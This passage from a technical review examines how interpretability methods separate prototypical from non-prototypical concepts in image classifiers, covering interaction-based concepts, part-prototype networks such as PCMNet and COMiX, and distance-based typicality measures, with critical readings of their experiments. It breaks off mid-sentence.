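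*Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, by Huilin Zhou and colleagues, provides somewhat more direct evidence. It shows several salient interactions from AlexNet and VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The interactions usually consisted of patches covering distinctive parts of the object. This supports the idea that strong interactions can be central to a class, but a few examples cannot show how common this is. Zhou and colleagues also say they do not think interactions fit human concepts exactly.

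### Four tests of whether interactions are concepts

We need some reason to treat strong interactions as concepts before asking whether they are prototypical. Li and Zhang consider that these interactions might be only a mathematical transformation of the network's output, because their effects add up to the output for any network. They reason that real concepts should have four further properties, and they tested for each.

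The image tasks were recognising the handwritten digit three, detecting eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities, and distinguishing birds from pieces of background. Other tasks used tic-tac-toe boards, wireless signal strengths, and three-dimensional shapes made of points. The image networks were LeNet, AlexNet, and several versions of VGG and ResNet.

| Property | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
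| Sparsity | Number of interactions at least 5% as strong as the strongest one | About 20 to 80 per input |
| Transfer across inputs | Share of an input's salient interactions found on a list of those most frequent in its class | More than 60–80%, usually with lists of 30 to 100 |
| Transfer across networks | Share of one network's salient interactions that are also salient in another | 50–95%, against less than 5% for random sets |
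| Discriminative power | Share of an interaction's salient effects that have its more common sign | Usually above 80% on average |

A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares and therefore 512 subsets, so 20 to 80 concepts would be 4% to 16% of them. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that 80% to 95% of interactions had almost no effect in their networks. There are therefore far fewer concepts than combinations, but still a long list for a person to read.

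Li and Zhang compared networks of the same design with different starting weights, as well as networks of different designs. The best evidence that strength matters is that the overlap increased when they counted only the stronger interactions in the first network, which means weaker interactions were more likely to be unique to one network. But part of the increase may come from the procedure. Li and Zhang raised the threshold for the first network from 5% to 30% of its strongest interaction but kept it at 5% for the second, so a strong interaction in the first network could count as shared even if its counterpart in the second was much weaker.

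Agreement between networks is also limited evidence that an interaction is prototypical, because networks trained on the same images can learn the same shortcut. If a photographer's watermark predicts the label "mallard" in the training data, two networks may both rely on it. An interaction among the regions the watermark covers would then transfer between the networks just as well as an interaction between the beak and the eye.

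"Discriminative power" here measures how consistently an interaction raises or lowers the score of a single class. If an interaction is salient in 40 pictures of a class and raises the class score in 36 of them, its discriminative power is 90%. If it lowered the score in all 40, its discriminative power would be 100%. The measure does not compare classes, so it differs from cue validity, which is the probability of the category given the feature. An interaction could raise the scores of both mallards and other ducks and still have high discriminative power for each.

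### Recurrence within a class

Transfer across inputs is the closest of the four tests to a test of prototypicality, because recurrence is one of the things the word can mean. For each class, Li and Zhang extracted the salient interactions from every input and counted how often each one occurred. They put the $k$ most frequent interactions on a list $D_k$ and calculated how much of a typical input's own set $\Omega_x$ the list covered:

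$$\rho(k) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|D_k \cap \Omega_x|}{|\Omega_x|}\right]$$

This test uses a higher threshold for salient interactions, 10% of the strongest. If 15 of a picture's 20 salient interactions are on the list, the list covers 75%. A random list of 100 interactions would cover about 20% of those on a tic-tac-toe board, so coverage of 60% to 80% suggests real regularity within the class.

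The frequencies in this test resemble category validity, the probability that a member of the category has the feature. However, Li and Zhang counted how often an interaction was strong, which can differ from how often the feature was present. Suppose a beak is visible in 95% of mallard pictures but interacts strongly with the eye in only 40%, because the plumage is enough for the classifier to recognize the others. The frequency would then be 40%, while the beak's category validity would be 95%.

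Testing for recurrence also requires a way to identify the same concept in two inputs. The method defines a concept as a set of input variables, so those variables must correspond from one input to the next. The squares of a tic-tac-toe board correspond because their positions are fixed, and the parts of the three-dimensional shapes, such as a motorbike's seat and wheels, correspond because people had already labelled them. The cells of a grid placed over ordinary photographs have no such correspondence. If one mallard's beak is at the top left and another's is at the bottom right, the method counts them as different concepts because they occupy different cells. The test therefore suits centred digits or aligned faces better than most photographs of animals.

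A related problem arises when the members of a class have little in common. A low frequency could then mean either that an interaction is peripheral or that it is central to one variety within the class. Li and Zhang treated the eight winning lines in tic-tac-toe as sub-categories and built their list for only one of them. A list for all winning boards would probably have to be much longer, because two wins may share no line. The members of the everyday categories that Rosch and Mervis studied also had little in common.

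The image tasks were also very broad. A beak may be enough to distinguish a bird from background, but it is little help in identifying the species. These tests therefore provide no evidence about which interactions are central to mallards as opposed to other ducks.

One of Li and Zhang's examples shows that a strong, recurring interaction does not always support its class. They applied the network PointNet to motorbikes. The combination of the light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score in all five examples they displayed, while the combination of the handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it. All of these parts are characteristic of motorbikes, so the negative effect may mean that the parts in the second combination partly substitute for one another.

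### Noise and shortcuts

Li and Zhang also looked for conditions that weaken these regularities. When they gave some of the wireless training data random labels, the network's interactions transferred less well between inputs and had less consistent signs. Adding random noise to the inputs had similar effects.

In their third case, they introduced a shortcut into the task of distinguishing birds from background by colouring every bird blue and every piece of background red. Networks trained on these pictures relied much less on interactions among several regions, presumably because the colour of each patch was enough evidence by itself.

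Sorting concepts by interaction strength could miss the network's most important cue. In the modified data, every bird picture contains blue, which largely determines the prediction. But if each blue patch contributes separately, the patches don't interact, and Cheng and colleagues' definition excludes single regions, so blue would not count as a concept.

### What the sparsity proof covers

Ren, Gao and colleagues' proof that strong interactions are few depends on conditions about how the output changes as regions are hidden. One of them limits how fast confidence can fall. If $\bar{u}(m)$ is the average rise in output above the fully masked picture when $m$ regions are visible, then for any smaller number $m'$ the proof assumes

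$$\frac{\bar{u}(m')}{\bar{u}(m)} \geq \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^p$$

where the exponent $p$ is a fixed number above one. With $p = 2$, for example, a picture with half its regions visible must keep at least a quarter of the average rise. Together with the other conditions, this implies that the number of strong interactions of a given size grows roughly as a power of the number of regions $n$, instead of doubling with each new region. For 30 regions, $n^2$ is 900, while the number of subsets is about a billion.

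The actual limit also depends on the threshold for a strong interaction and on how much positive and negative interactions cancel out. If only a tenth of their total strength remains after cancellation, the limit is ten times as high as with no cancellation, so the proof guarantees much less.

Ren, Gao and colleagues describe three situations in which sparsity fails:

- Random noise in the output affects every interaction. The variance of the noise doubles with each region added to the set.
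- The output could depend on whether the number of visible regions is odd or even. They consider this unrealistic for a classifier.
- Many regions can be interchangeable, as when any blue patch is enough to indicate sky. They propose treating the whole sky as one concept and analysing what remains.

The sky example matters because backgrounds are often candidates for peripheral concepts, and they are where a list of interactions is most likely to become unmanageable.

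Even where the proof holds, it limits only the number of strong interactions in a single picture. Suppose a network computed its mallard score as a weighted sum of the pixels in one region, which contains the photographer's mark. This network could satisfy all the conditions, and only the mark would affect the score. The explanation would be as sparse as possible, but the mark is not prototypical of mallards.

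### Textures, shapes and outliers

Another study from the group gives some idea of the variety of patterns that can produce strong interactions. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*, measured the interaction between two regions, $i$ and $j$, while exactly $m$ other regions were visible:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{|L|=m}\left[f(L \cup \{i,j\}) - f(L \cup \{i\}) - f(L \cup \{j\}) + f(L)\right]$$

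The average covers all contexts $L$ of $m$ regions, where $m$ is the order of the interaction. The order is low when few regions besides the pair are visible and high when most of the picture is visible. Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley interaction index for the pair.

Low-order interactions mainly reflected local edges, colours and textures. In networks with standard 3 × 3 filters, their sign was also more consistent across contexts than that of middle-order interactions. For example, a small patch of rape blossom is good evidence for its class. Low-order interactions are therefore plausible candidates for features that many pictures of a class share.

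High-order interactions came from several sources. To find one of them, Cheng, Chu and colleagues pasted bird heads onto Tiny ImageNet pictures and trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on two tasks. In one, the network had to distinguish whole heads from partial heads. In the other, it had to detect whether there was a head at all, for which a beak or an eye was enough. The first task led to more high-order interactions, probably because the network had to use the whole shape.

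They also created outliers by adding slight noise to some training pictures and giving them random labels. They made between 50 and 300 outliers for Tiny ImageNet, and between 30 and 90 for Caltech 101, a collection of object photographs. ResNet-18 relied more on high-order interactions for the outliers than for normal pictures, and the difference appeared when more than 80% of the other regions were visible. A network can learn a random label only by memorising the picture, which explains why it would use nearly all of the picture.

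These results are evidence against treating every strong interaction as a prototypical concept. In ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 had strong high-order interactions for hourglasses, a class whose members look very similar. It also had them for the red-breasted merganser, a sea duck, but there the interactions were between the bird and the surrounding water. So strong high-order interactions can come from a shape common to the class, from an object and its usual background, or from a memorised exception.

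However, the outliers were artificial. A mislabelled picture of a chair is different from a correctly labelled but unusual bird, such as a penguin. The experiment is evidence that strong interactions can come from memorisation, but we can't infer from it how a network handles real atypical members of a class.

### Which interactions carry over to new pictures

A concept that recurs only in the training pictures is a weak candidate for a prototypical concept, so Zhou and colleagues compared interactions in training data with interactions in test data. They grouped the interactions by order, which here means the number of regions in the set. In the study of textures and shapes, order instead means the number of other regions visible.

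For each set of regions, they calculated the average effect over a class's training inputs and over its test inputs. To measure similarity, they added up the smaller of each set's two averages and divided by the sum of the larger ones, treating positive and negative effects separately. Suppose two sets have average effects of 2 and 1 in training and 1.5 and 0.5 in testing. The similarity is (1.5 + 0.5) / (2 + 1), or about 0.67. A value of 1 would mean the averages were identical.

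Interactions among a few regions were usually more similar between training and test data than interactions among many. This held for networks trained on census records and on television news data, and for AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 trained on handwritten digits. The comparison averages over all interactions of a given size, so it does not establish whether any particular strong interaction will recur.

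Zhou and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to small changes. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that when the input varies randomly, the variation in an interaction's effect grows roughly exponentially with the size of the set, and their measurements followed this pattern. In another test on AlexNet and VGG-11, they altered pictures slightly to mislead the network. Larger salient interactions were more likely to change sign, so that a combination that had supported the class now counted against it.

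Networks trained with up to 30% incorrect labels usually had stronger interactions among many regions than networks trained on correct labels. If we sorted the concepts of such a network by strength alone, patterns it had memorised could rank among the salient ones.

Together, the studies suggest that an interaction's size should count as well as its strength. But size is a poor measure of how simple a concept is for people. Zhou and colleagues point out that a small ball and a large ball are equally easy for people to understand, but the large one covers more pixels and is more complex for the network. Similarly, a mallard's beak may cover two regions in a distant photograph and 30 in a close-up. The beak is equally characteristic of the species in both, but an interaction among 30 regions is less likely to recur in new pictures.

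### Older and newer networks

The image experiments in these papers date from 2021 to 2023, and most of the networks are older designs, from LeNet (1998) to ResNet (2016). None is a vision transformer, a newer design that divides a picture into patches and can combine distant patches from the first layer onwards. Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other designs because the sparsity proof does not assume a particular one. But the proof has conditions that a new network may not meet, and it does not predict which interactions will recur.

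Some evidence also suggests that a network's design affects which interactions are consistent. When Cheng, Chu and colleagues replaced the standard filters with much larger ones (7 by 7 or 11 by 11 cells), higher-order interactions became more consistent than lower-order ones. A network that combines distant regions early might therefore have a different pattern of interactions from the networks in these studies.

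Shen and colleagues tested a larger and newer network, but it was a language model, OPT-1.3b, with 1.3 billion parameters. They used a similarity measure like Zhou's to compare the interactions in pairs of sentences that led to the same next word. The average similarity was 0.57 for the five strongest interactions in each sentence and 0.42 for the 30 strongest. As in Li and Zhang's comparison of networks, the strongest interactions were the most likely to recur.

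One of Shen and colleagues' examples shows that a strong effect can lead a model to the wrong answer. The model completed a sentence about Isaac Newton's birthplace with "the village of Newton". The strongest effect behind this answer came from the word "Newton" in the sentence, at 6.26, and the next strongest was 1.57.

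## How does a part-prototype network separate shared concepts from the rest?

Interactions are tied to image regions, so it is hard to match the same part across images. Part-prototype networks avoid this problem by learning what a part looks like and searching each image for it. ProtoPNet and many of its successors do not use features that resemble none of their prototypes. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces PCMNet, which classifies images using both prototypical concepts and these leftover features, which it labels "non-prototypical concepts".

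### From patches to parts

ProtoPNet (2019) works on the feature maps that its convolutional layers produce. With $D$ maps, each location has $D$ values, which describe one patch of the picture. A prototype is also a list of $D$ values, so the network can measure its similarity to any patch. According to the survey *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), training rewards the network when a picture contains patches similar to the prototypes of its own class and dissimilar to those of other classes. Each prototype has to correspond to a patch from a training picture, so a user can look at that patch.

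The survey adds that users have to prune the prototypes to make sure they show the object and not the background. Without pruning, a patch of water could become a prototype for ducks, because many pictures of ducks show water as well as wings.

Two patches can also be similar as lists of numbers but look different to people. Huang, Xue and colleagues call this a semantic gap in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) and note that it makes the explanations fragile. *PIP-Net* (2023), which presents another patch-based network, suggests that the gap arises because earlier networks regulate their prototypes only at the class level. For example, if a class contains pictures of either a sun or a dog, both are evidence for the same label, so class-level rules alone do little to make the network learn separate prototypes for them.

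PIP-Net still uses patches of a fixed size, which Alehdaghi's group considers the main limitation of both networks. A small patch cannot cover a large part, such as a car's fender, so several prototypes may each cover a piece of it, making the explanation repetitive. A very small patch may also lack the context that makes a part recognisable. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of repetition in which three of the four most active prototypes for one bird covered overlapping areas near its wing, while the explanation missed its legs and tail.

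### Dividing a picture into parts and a remainder

PCMNet replaces patches with regions whose size and shape it learns. It starts with ResNet-50, a convolutional network that has already learned from other pictures, and uses the feature maps from this network. For every location $a$ on the maps, PCMNet calculates $K+1$ weights that sum to one:

$$\sum_{p=1}^{K+1} M_p(a) = 1$$

The first $K$ weights measure how strongly the location belongs to each of $K$ parts, such as a head or a wing, and the last measures how strongly it belongs to none of them. The table uses invented numbers to show how a network with only two parts might assign weights to four locations in a photograph of an albatross.

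| Location | Head | Wing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Where the neck meets the wing | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Foot | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Sea | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

PCMNet multiplies the feature maps by the weights for a part, applies another convolution, and averages the result over all locations. This gives a list of 512 numbers, $\mathbf{f}_p$, that describes the part in this picture. The division into parts is soft, so the location at the base of the neck contributes to the head, the wing and the remainder.

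PCMNet learns to find parts without part labels, using a method and three training penalties from PDiscoNet, an earlier part-discovery network. The first penalises parts that are scattered instead of forming a compact, connected region. The second requires the part maps to move with the picture, so that if we rotate or shift a photograph of a bird, the region for its head rotates or shifts too. The third requires every part to appear in at least some of the pictures in each training batch of 32.

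Alehdaghi and colleagues add a penalty of their own, the marginal cluster center loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mcc}} = \sum_{p=1}^{K}\left([\,|\mathbf{f}_p - \mathbf{c}_p| - m_1]_+ + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{q \neq p}[\,m_2 - |\mathbf{c}_p - \mathbf{c}_q|\,]_+\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_p$ is the part-prototype, a learned vector that all classes share, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The margins are $m_1 = 0.3$ and $m_2 = 1.5$. A head feature 0.2 from the head prototype incurs no penalty, while one 0.5 away incurs a penalty of 0.2. Two prototypes that are 1.1 apart incur a penalty of 0.4 before the division by $K$, and no penalty once they are at least 1.5 apart.

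If the network satisfies both margins, any two head features are at most 0.6 apart, and a head feature and a wing feature are at least 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.9 apart. The parts therefore stay separate, but the features of an albatross's head can still differ from those of a sparrow's, which the network needs to tell the species apart.

At the start of training, the classification loss has a weight of zero, and none of the four penalties above uses class labels. PCMNet therefore first learns to find compact regions that recur across pictures, whether or not they help identify the class. Later, the classification loss has a weight of 2 and the whole network trains together. From then on, a part's usefulness for classification can affect its boundaries, but only indirectly.

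### From shared parts to concepts for each class

In PCMNet, a part-prototype is a part that recurs, such as a car's light, and a concept is a variation of that part, such as a rectangular or circular light. To find the concepts, PCMNet takes one class and one part at a time, collects that part's features from all the class's training pictures, and clusters them with the DBSCAN algorithm. The average of each cluster becomes a concept.

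DBSCAN forms a cluster wherever enough points lie close together, so the analyst does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance. PCMNet produced 3,092 concepts for the 196 car models in the Stanford Cars data set (about 16 per model) and 2,954 for the 200 bird species in CUB-200 (about 15 per species).

Classes therefore share parts but do not initially share concepts. The list has separate entries for the rectangular lights of two car models, even if the lights look alike. Alehdaghi and colleagues tested the effect of merging similar concepts, including those from different classes. Mild merging reduced the Cars list from 3,092 concepts to 1,657 and accuracy from 90.2% to 86.2%. The most aggressive merging left 454 concepts and an accuracy of 74.7%. Small differences in the same part between car models seem to matter a great deal for this task.

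Some clusters may also reflect the photographer's position instead of a design feature. The researchers cite headlights and rear lights, whose visibility depends largely on whether the camera faced the front or back of the car, as an example of variation within a class.

PCMNet then compares the parts of a new picture with the list by calculating the cosine similarity between each concept's centre and the corresponding part feature. Cosine similarity measures how closely the proportions of two lists of numbers match. The results form a vector $\mathbf{z}$ that describes the picture, with one entry per concept. In one of the paper's illustrations, the strongest entries for a Dodge Durango correspond to "lofty fenders", "shiny metal grille" and "square-shaped lights". The network learns vectors without names, so these descriptions presumably come from people who looked at the matching pictures.

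A variation can fail to become a concept because standard DBSCAN treats isolated points as noise and assigns them to no cluster. If one car in the training set has an unusual headlight, the headlight probably doesn't produce a concept. It doesn't necessarily go to the remainder either, because the network may still recognise it as a light. Its main effect would then be a lower similarity to the usual lights of that car model. The remainder therefore doesn't contain everything unusual in a picture.

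### What the remainder contains

The weights in the last column of the albatross table define the remainder. PCMNet multiplies the feature maps by these weights and applies a convolution, as it does for the parts, but then takes the maximum over all locations instead of the average. The result is another list of 512 features, $\mathbf{g}$, which the paper calls non-prototypical concepts. A maximum probably suits small details better, because averaging over a whole picture would dilute a cue that covers only a few locations.

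The remainder covers both the background and any part of the object that belongs to none of the $K$ parts. In the albatross photograph, it includes the sea and the foot. Taking the maximum mixes them further, because each of the 512 numbers can come from a different location, such as the foot for one and a wave for another. A large contribution from $\mathbf{g}$ therefore does not show whether the network used the bird or its surroundings.

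Alehdaghi and colleagues keep the remainder to preserve cues that help to identify a class but are not shared with other classes. They give examples in the extended version of the paper. One is the "cargo" feature of certain vehicles, which appears in only a small share of the cars but is highly informative. Another is the webbed feet of albatrosses, which help to identify the bird even though feet in general do not distinguish bird species well enough to get a prototype. They show where these features are by marking a patch around the strongest response, as ProtoPNet and PIP-Net do.

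PCMNet treats webbed feet as non-prototypical because it searches for parts that recur across the whole data set, and webbed feet are rare among the 200 bird species. But all albatrosses have webbed feet, so the feature's category validity is as high as it could be, apart from pictures in which the feet are hidden. Someone who ranked the features of albatrosses alone would probably call webbed feet prototypical.

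Influence plays no direct role in the split either. PCMNet calculates its class scores as

$$\mathbf{o} = W_1^{\top}\mathbf{z} + W_2^{\top}\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{b}$$

where $W_1$ contains the weights for the concepts, $W_2$ the weights for the remainder, and $\mathbf{b}$ a constant for each class. Suppose that two concepts have values of 0.9 and 0.8 in a picture and weights of 3 and 2 for the class "albatross". They add 2.7 + 1.6 = 4.3 to the score. If one remainder feature has a value of 2 and a weight of 2.5, it adds 5. The "non-prototypical" feature has then contributed more than both prototypical concepts together.

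Training may even encourage this. To keep explanations short, PCMNet adds a sparsity penalty to its classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\left((1-\gamma)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W_1\rVert_F + \gamma\lVert W_1\rVert_1\right)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, measures how well the scores predict the correct labels. The rest is a penalty with two parts. The first part discourages large weights, and the second adds up the absolute values of the weights in $W_1$, which pushes many of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between its two parts.

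The sparsity penalty does not include $W_2$. If the same evidence is available through a concept and through the remainder, the loss is lower when the network uses the remainder. This is a weakness in a network meant to be understood through its concepts, because the 512 remainder features have no cluster centres and no assigned part. The penalty shortens the list of concepts behind a prediction, but it does not limit how much of the prediction comes from the remainder.

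### Accuracy and deletion tests

Alehdaghi and colleagues compare PCMNet with a baseline network and four other networks with built-in explanations: ProtoPNet, PIP-Net, ProtoViT and MCPNet. ProtoViT learns prototypes in a vision transformer, and MCPNet finds concepts at several levels of a network (*MCPNet*, 2024). Each cell of the table gives the number for Stanford Cars first, then the number for CUB-200.

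| Network | Accuracy (%) | Drop after deleting 1 concept | Drop after deleting 5 concepts | Sparseness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.1 / 81.2 | 1.54 / 2.43 | 6.61 / 5.73 | 22.74 / 24.14 | 65.4 / 60.3 |
| ProtoPNet | 84.5 / 81.45 | 9.3 / 9.36 | 80.12 / 75.50 | 60.92 / 79.51 | 69.6 / 63.6 |
| PIP-Net | 86.46 / 82.0 | 9.43 / 9.40 | 93.15 / 89.77 | 63.19 / 77.83 | 60.8 / 65.9 |
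| ProtoViT | 91.84 / 85.3 | 11.74 / 14.22 | 75.66 / 58.98 | 51.23 / 54.93 | 57.3 / 56.4 |
| MCPNet | 80.15 / 80.1 | 14.78 / 24.60 | 88.02 / 67.30 | 60.42 / 50.33 | 64.26 / 58.4 |
| PCMNet | 90.15 / 85.1 | 59.33 / 54.34 | 91.73 / 89.84 | 57.45 / 58.67 | 71.5 / 68.5 |

PCMNet is more accurate than the baseline by about six points on Cars and four on CUB-200. ProtoViT is slightly more accurate than PCMNet on both, but it uses a different kind of underlying network, so its advantage may have little to do with prototypes.

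The deletion test measures faithfulness. The researchers rank the concepts by their contribution to the prediction (value times weight) and remove the strongest ones. A large drop suggests that the network depends on the concepts the explanation names. The paper describes the measure as a drop in confidence in one place and a drop in accuracy in another. It can't be a loss in percentage points of accuracy, because PCMNet's drop of 91.73 on Cars is larger than its accuracy of 90.15%. It may be a relative loss.

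Whatever the unit, removing a single concept affects PCMNet much more than the other networks. This supports its explanations, but it also means its predictions often depend heavily on one concept. The advantage disappears after five deletions, when PIP-Net has the largest drop on Cars and is almost level with PCMNet on CUB-200.

PCMNet also has lower sparseness than three networks on Cars and two on CUB-200, where ProtoPNet scores about 21 points higher. Sparseness is high when a few concepts have much larger values than the rest. PCMNet has a sparsity penalty, but it applies to the weights, while sparseness is measured on the concept values. Two lights of similar design can both have a high cosine similarity to the same part feature, even if only one has a weight above zero.

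Stability measures whether different subsets of the data lead to similar concepts, and PCMNet has the highest score on both data sets. Of all the networks, PCMNet also had the lowest average similarity between the concept vectors of pictures from different classes, at 2.97 on Cars and 3.37 on CUB-200. For pictures of the same class, its similarity was 57.84 on Cars, above the other prototype networks but well below the baseline's 83.45. On CUB-200 it was level with the baseline, at about 57.4.

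To find out which components were responsible, the researchers started from PDiscoNet without concept learning and added each component separately. This baseline has an accuracy of 81.2% on Cars, while the baseline in the main comparison has 84.1%.

| Version | Cars: accuracy (%) | Cars: drop after 3 deletions | CUB-200: accuracy (%) | CUB-200: drop after 3 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoNet baseline | 81.2 | 5.4 | 82.3 | 4.9 |
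| With the margin loss | 87.8 | 9.2 | 84.9 | 8.9 |
| With the concept list | 85.8 | 58.6 | 82.5 | 55.3 |
| With both (PCMNet) | 90.2 | 67.4 | 85.1 | 64.9 |

The margin loss accounts for much of the gain in accuracy, and the concept list accounts for most of the gain in the deletion test. Some of the gain in the deletion test may come from how the test works. An ordinary network usually spreads the evidence for a class over many features, so removing three of them changes the output little. A classifier with a sparsity penalty concentrates the evidence in fewer features, so each deletion is likely to change the output more, even if the features are no more meaningful to a person.

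The merging experiment gives another reason for caution. Accuracy was 15.5 points lower with the shortest list of concepts than with the longest, while the drop after three deletions stayed between 65.1 and 67.9. A set of concepts can therefore score high on the deletion test and still be much worse for classification.

### Covering the strongest concept

Alehdaghi and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and PCMNet on partly hidden objects. They covered 10%, 20% or 30% of each image with a rectangle centred on the tested network's most active concept. PCMNet's accuracy fell more gradually than that of the other two, and they report a 7.2% advantage for it with 30% of the image covered.

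The researchers attribute this to the variety of PCMNet's concepts, which lets the network use parts that remain visible. But if other concepts can take over so easily, it is unclear why deleting one does so much damage. Perhaps the visible edges of a half-covered headlight still activate the same concept. The rectangle's position may also matter, because PCMNet's regions can be large. Covering the centre of a large region may leave much of it visible, while the same rectangle would hide one of PIP-Net's patches completely.

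The remainder $\mathbf{g}$ could also explain the result. When the rectangle hides a car's grille, $\mathbf{g}$ still contains evidence from the bodywork and background outside the rectangle. The researchers did not repeat the test without $\mathbf{g}$, so the result cannot be credited to the shared parts alone.

### How much each side of the split contributes

Alehdaghi and colleagues compared the complete network with a version that used only the prototypical concepts $\mathbf{z}$ and another that used only the remainder features $\mathbf{g}$. This comparison, in an appendix to the extended version, is the most direct evidence on the split.

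| Features used | Cars: accuracy (%) | Cars: drop after 1 and 5 deletions | CUB-200: accuracy (%) | CUB-200: drop after 1 and 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical only | 86.2 | 61.8 and 92.63 | 84.5 | 56.8 and 87.4 |
| Remainder only | 79.4 | 42.80 and 75.73 | 78.15 | 35.9 and 67.7 |
| Both | 87.5 | 59.33 and 91.73 | 86.0 | 55.7 and 87.3 |

The complete network's accuracies differ from those in the conference version, which are 90.15% on Cars and 85.1% on CUB-200. But the deletion figures for Cars are the same in both versions, so some of the numbers probably come from different runs. The rows of this table are safer to compare with one another than with the main results.

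The shared parts account for most of the network's accuracy. Adding the rest raises it by 1.3 points on Cars and 1.5 points on CUB-200. These gains are small, and the table gives no range over repeated runs, so chance could explain part of them.

However, the supposedly non-prototypical features alone identify the correct car model in 79.4% of pictures, which is about 92% of the accuracy of the prototypical concepts. Random guessing among the 196 models would be right about 0.5% of the time. Combining the two sets of features adds so little accuracy that they must contain much of the same information.

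There are several possible reasons for this overlap:

- The $K$ parts may leave much of the object uncovered, so that the remainder includes many ordinary details of a car or a bird.
- The background may help to identify the class, for example if most pictures of albatrosses show the sea.
- Each location in the later layers of ResNet-50 receives information from a wide area of the picture, so a location beside a headlight can carry information about the headlight.
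- If the researchers trained the remainder-only version separately, the classification loss would have pushed useful details into the remainder, because the network had no other way to use them.

The experiment does not distinguish between these reasons. Repeating it with the background masked out would at least show how much of the remainder's accuracy comes from the object. If most of it came from the background, $\mathbf{g}$ might be a collection of shortcuts, but if most came from the object, many of the features that PCMNet labels non-prototypical would be ordinary characteristics of the class.

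Features outside the shared parts can be highly influential, at least when the network has nothing else to use. In the remainder-only network for Cars, removing the single strongest feature causes a drop of 42.80, almost three times as large as MCPNet's drop in the main comparison. The paper does not report how often a remainder feature makes the largest contribution in the complete network.

The paper's conclusion that the complete network "achieves the best results across both datasets" is true only of accuracy. The prototypical-only version has slightly larger drops in the deletion test on both data sets. We would expect this if the non-prototypical concepts provide backup evidence, because the complete network then loses less when one of its main concepts is removed.

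A plot that places similar part features close together gives further evidence that the parts are shared. Features of the same part form clear clusters, and many clusters include several classes. This fits the idea that PCMNet finds lights or wheels in general, not just those of one car model. But the margin loss trains the network to produce such clusters, so the plot mainly confirms that training worked.

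### Networks without a remainder

Other recent part-prototype networks treat the leftover features differently. Zhu's group removes the background before the network learns its prototypes. Their method starts from a vision transformer that has learned to describe images without labels, uses a separate module to select the patches that belong to the object, and sorts the selected patches of each class into $K$ clusters. Every patch must join exactly one cluster, and all clusters must receive roughly equal numbers of patches. The average of each cluster becomes a prototype, and the class score is a weighted average of the best match for each prototype:

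$$\text{score}_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^c \cdot \max_{\text{patches}} \text{sim}(\text{patch}, P_k^c)$$

There is no equivalent of $W_2\mathbf{g}$, so all the evidence passes through prototypes that a person can inspect. The prototypes also belong to individual classes, so webbed feet could contribute to a prototype for albatrosses even if they didn't recur in other species.

The clusters must also be equal in size, so with five clusters, each holds about a fifth of the object's patches. If the feet make up only 2% of an albatross, they must share a cluster with something much larger, such as the belly, and the cluster's average will mostly describe the belly. This method is therefore likely to blur a small, distinctive detail into a shared part, whereas PCMNet can keep the two separate.

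Zhu and colleagues also measure how much of the object their prototypes cover. They combine the regions that the prototypes highlight, then divide the area this combined region shares with the object's outline by the total area the two cover together. The same measurement for PCMNet's $K$ parts would help show how much of each car or bird ends up in the remainder.

COMiX, a method that Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025) present in a paper of the same name, uses a statistical criterion instead of a spatial one. For each class it selects the features with the highest mutual information with the class label:

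$$I(X,Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing the value of a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero if the two are unrelated, no matter how often the feature occurs. Wings would therefore score close to zero if every picture in the data set showed them. Webbed feet could score highly for albatrosses if few other species in the data have them. COMiX calls the features it selects class-defining, so the same feature could be class-defining in COMiX and non-prototypical in PCMNet.

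To classify a picture, COMiX first finds the most similar training image overall and takes its label as a provisional answer. It then looks up the class-defining features for that label. For each of these features, it finds the training images with the closest values and counts their labels as votes. It predicts the label with the most votes.

Features that COMiX does not select cannot vote, but they still affect the prediction. COMiX first assigns a provisional label by comparing complete sets of features, and that label determines which features vote. A background feature could therefore lead COMiX to choose the wrong provisional label and then use the wrong features for the vote. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that two pictures with the same explanation must receive the same prediction, but they assume that every vote agrees with the provisional label. When any vote disagrees with that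 label, the proof does not apply, and unselected features may have influenced the prediction without appearing in its explanation.

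## How do distance-based methods tell usual from unusual concept use?

COMiX and PCMNet fix their central features before processing a new picture. Other methods start with whole pictures, treating each picture of a class as a point in a feature space. They find the centre of these points and measure how far a new picture lies from it. An analyst can then see which features account for most of the distance. The Computational Prototype Model uses a classifier's activations and final weights for this, and PCX uses concept relevance.

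### A class centre built from confident predictions

In *Prototypicality effects in global semantic description of objects* (2018), Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos proposed using an image's distance from the centre of its class as a typicality score. They developed the idea into the Computational Prototype Model in *Global Semantic Description of Objects based on Prototype Theory* (2019) and added further experiments in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (2021). They wanted classifiers to reproduce the degrees of typicality that Rosch had found in people's categories.

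The model needs a trained classifier. For each image, it takes the activations $f_1, \dots, f_m$ of the last layer before the class scores, which are 4,096 numbers in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50. The network calculates the score of class $i$ as

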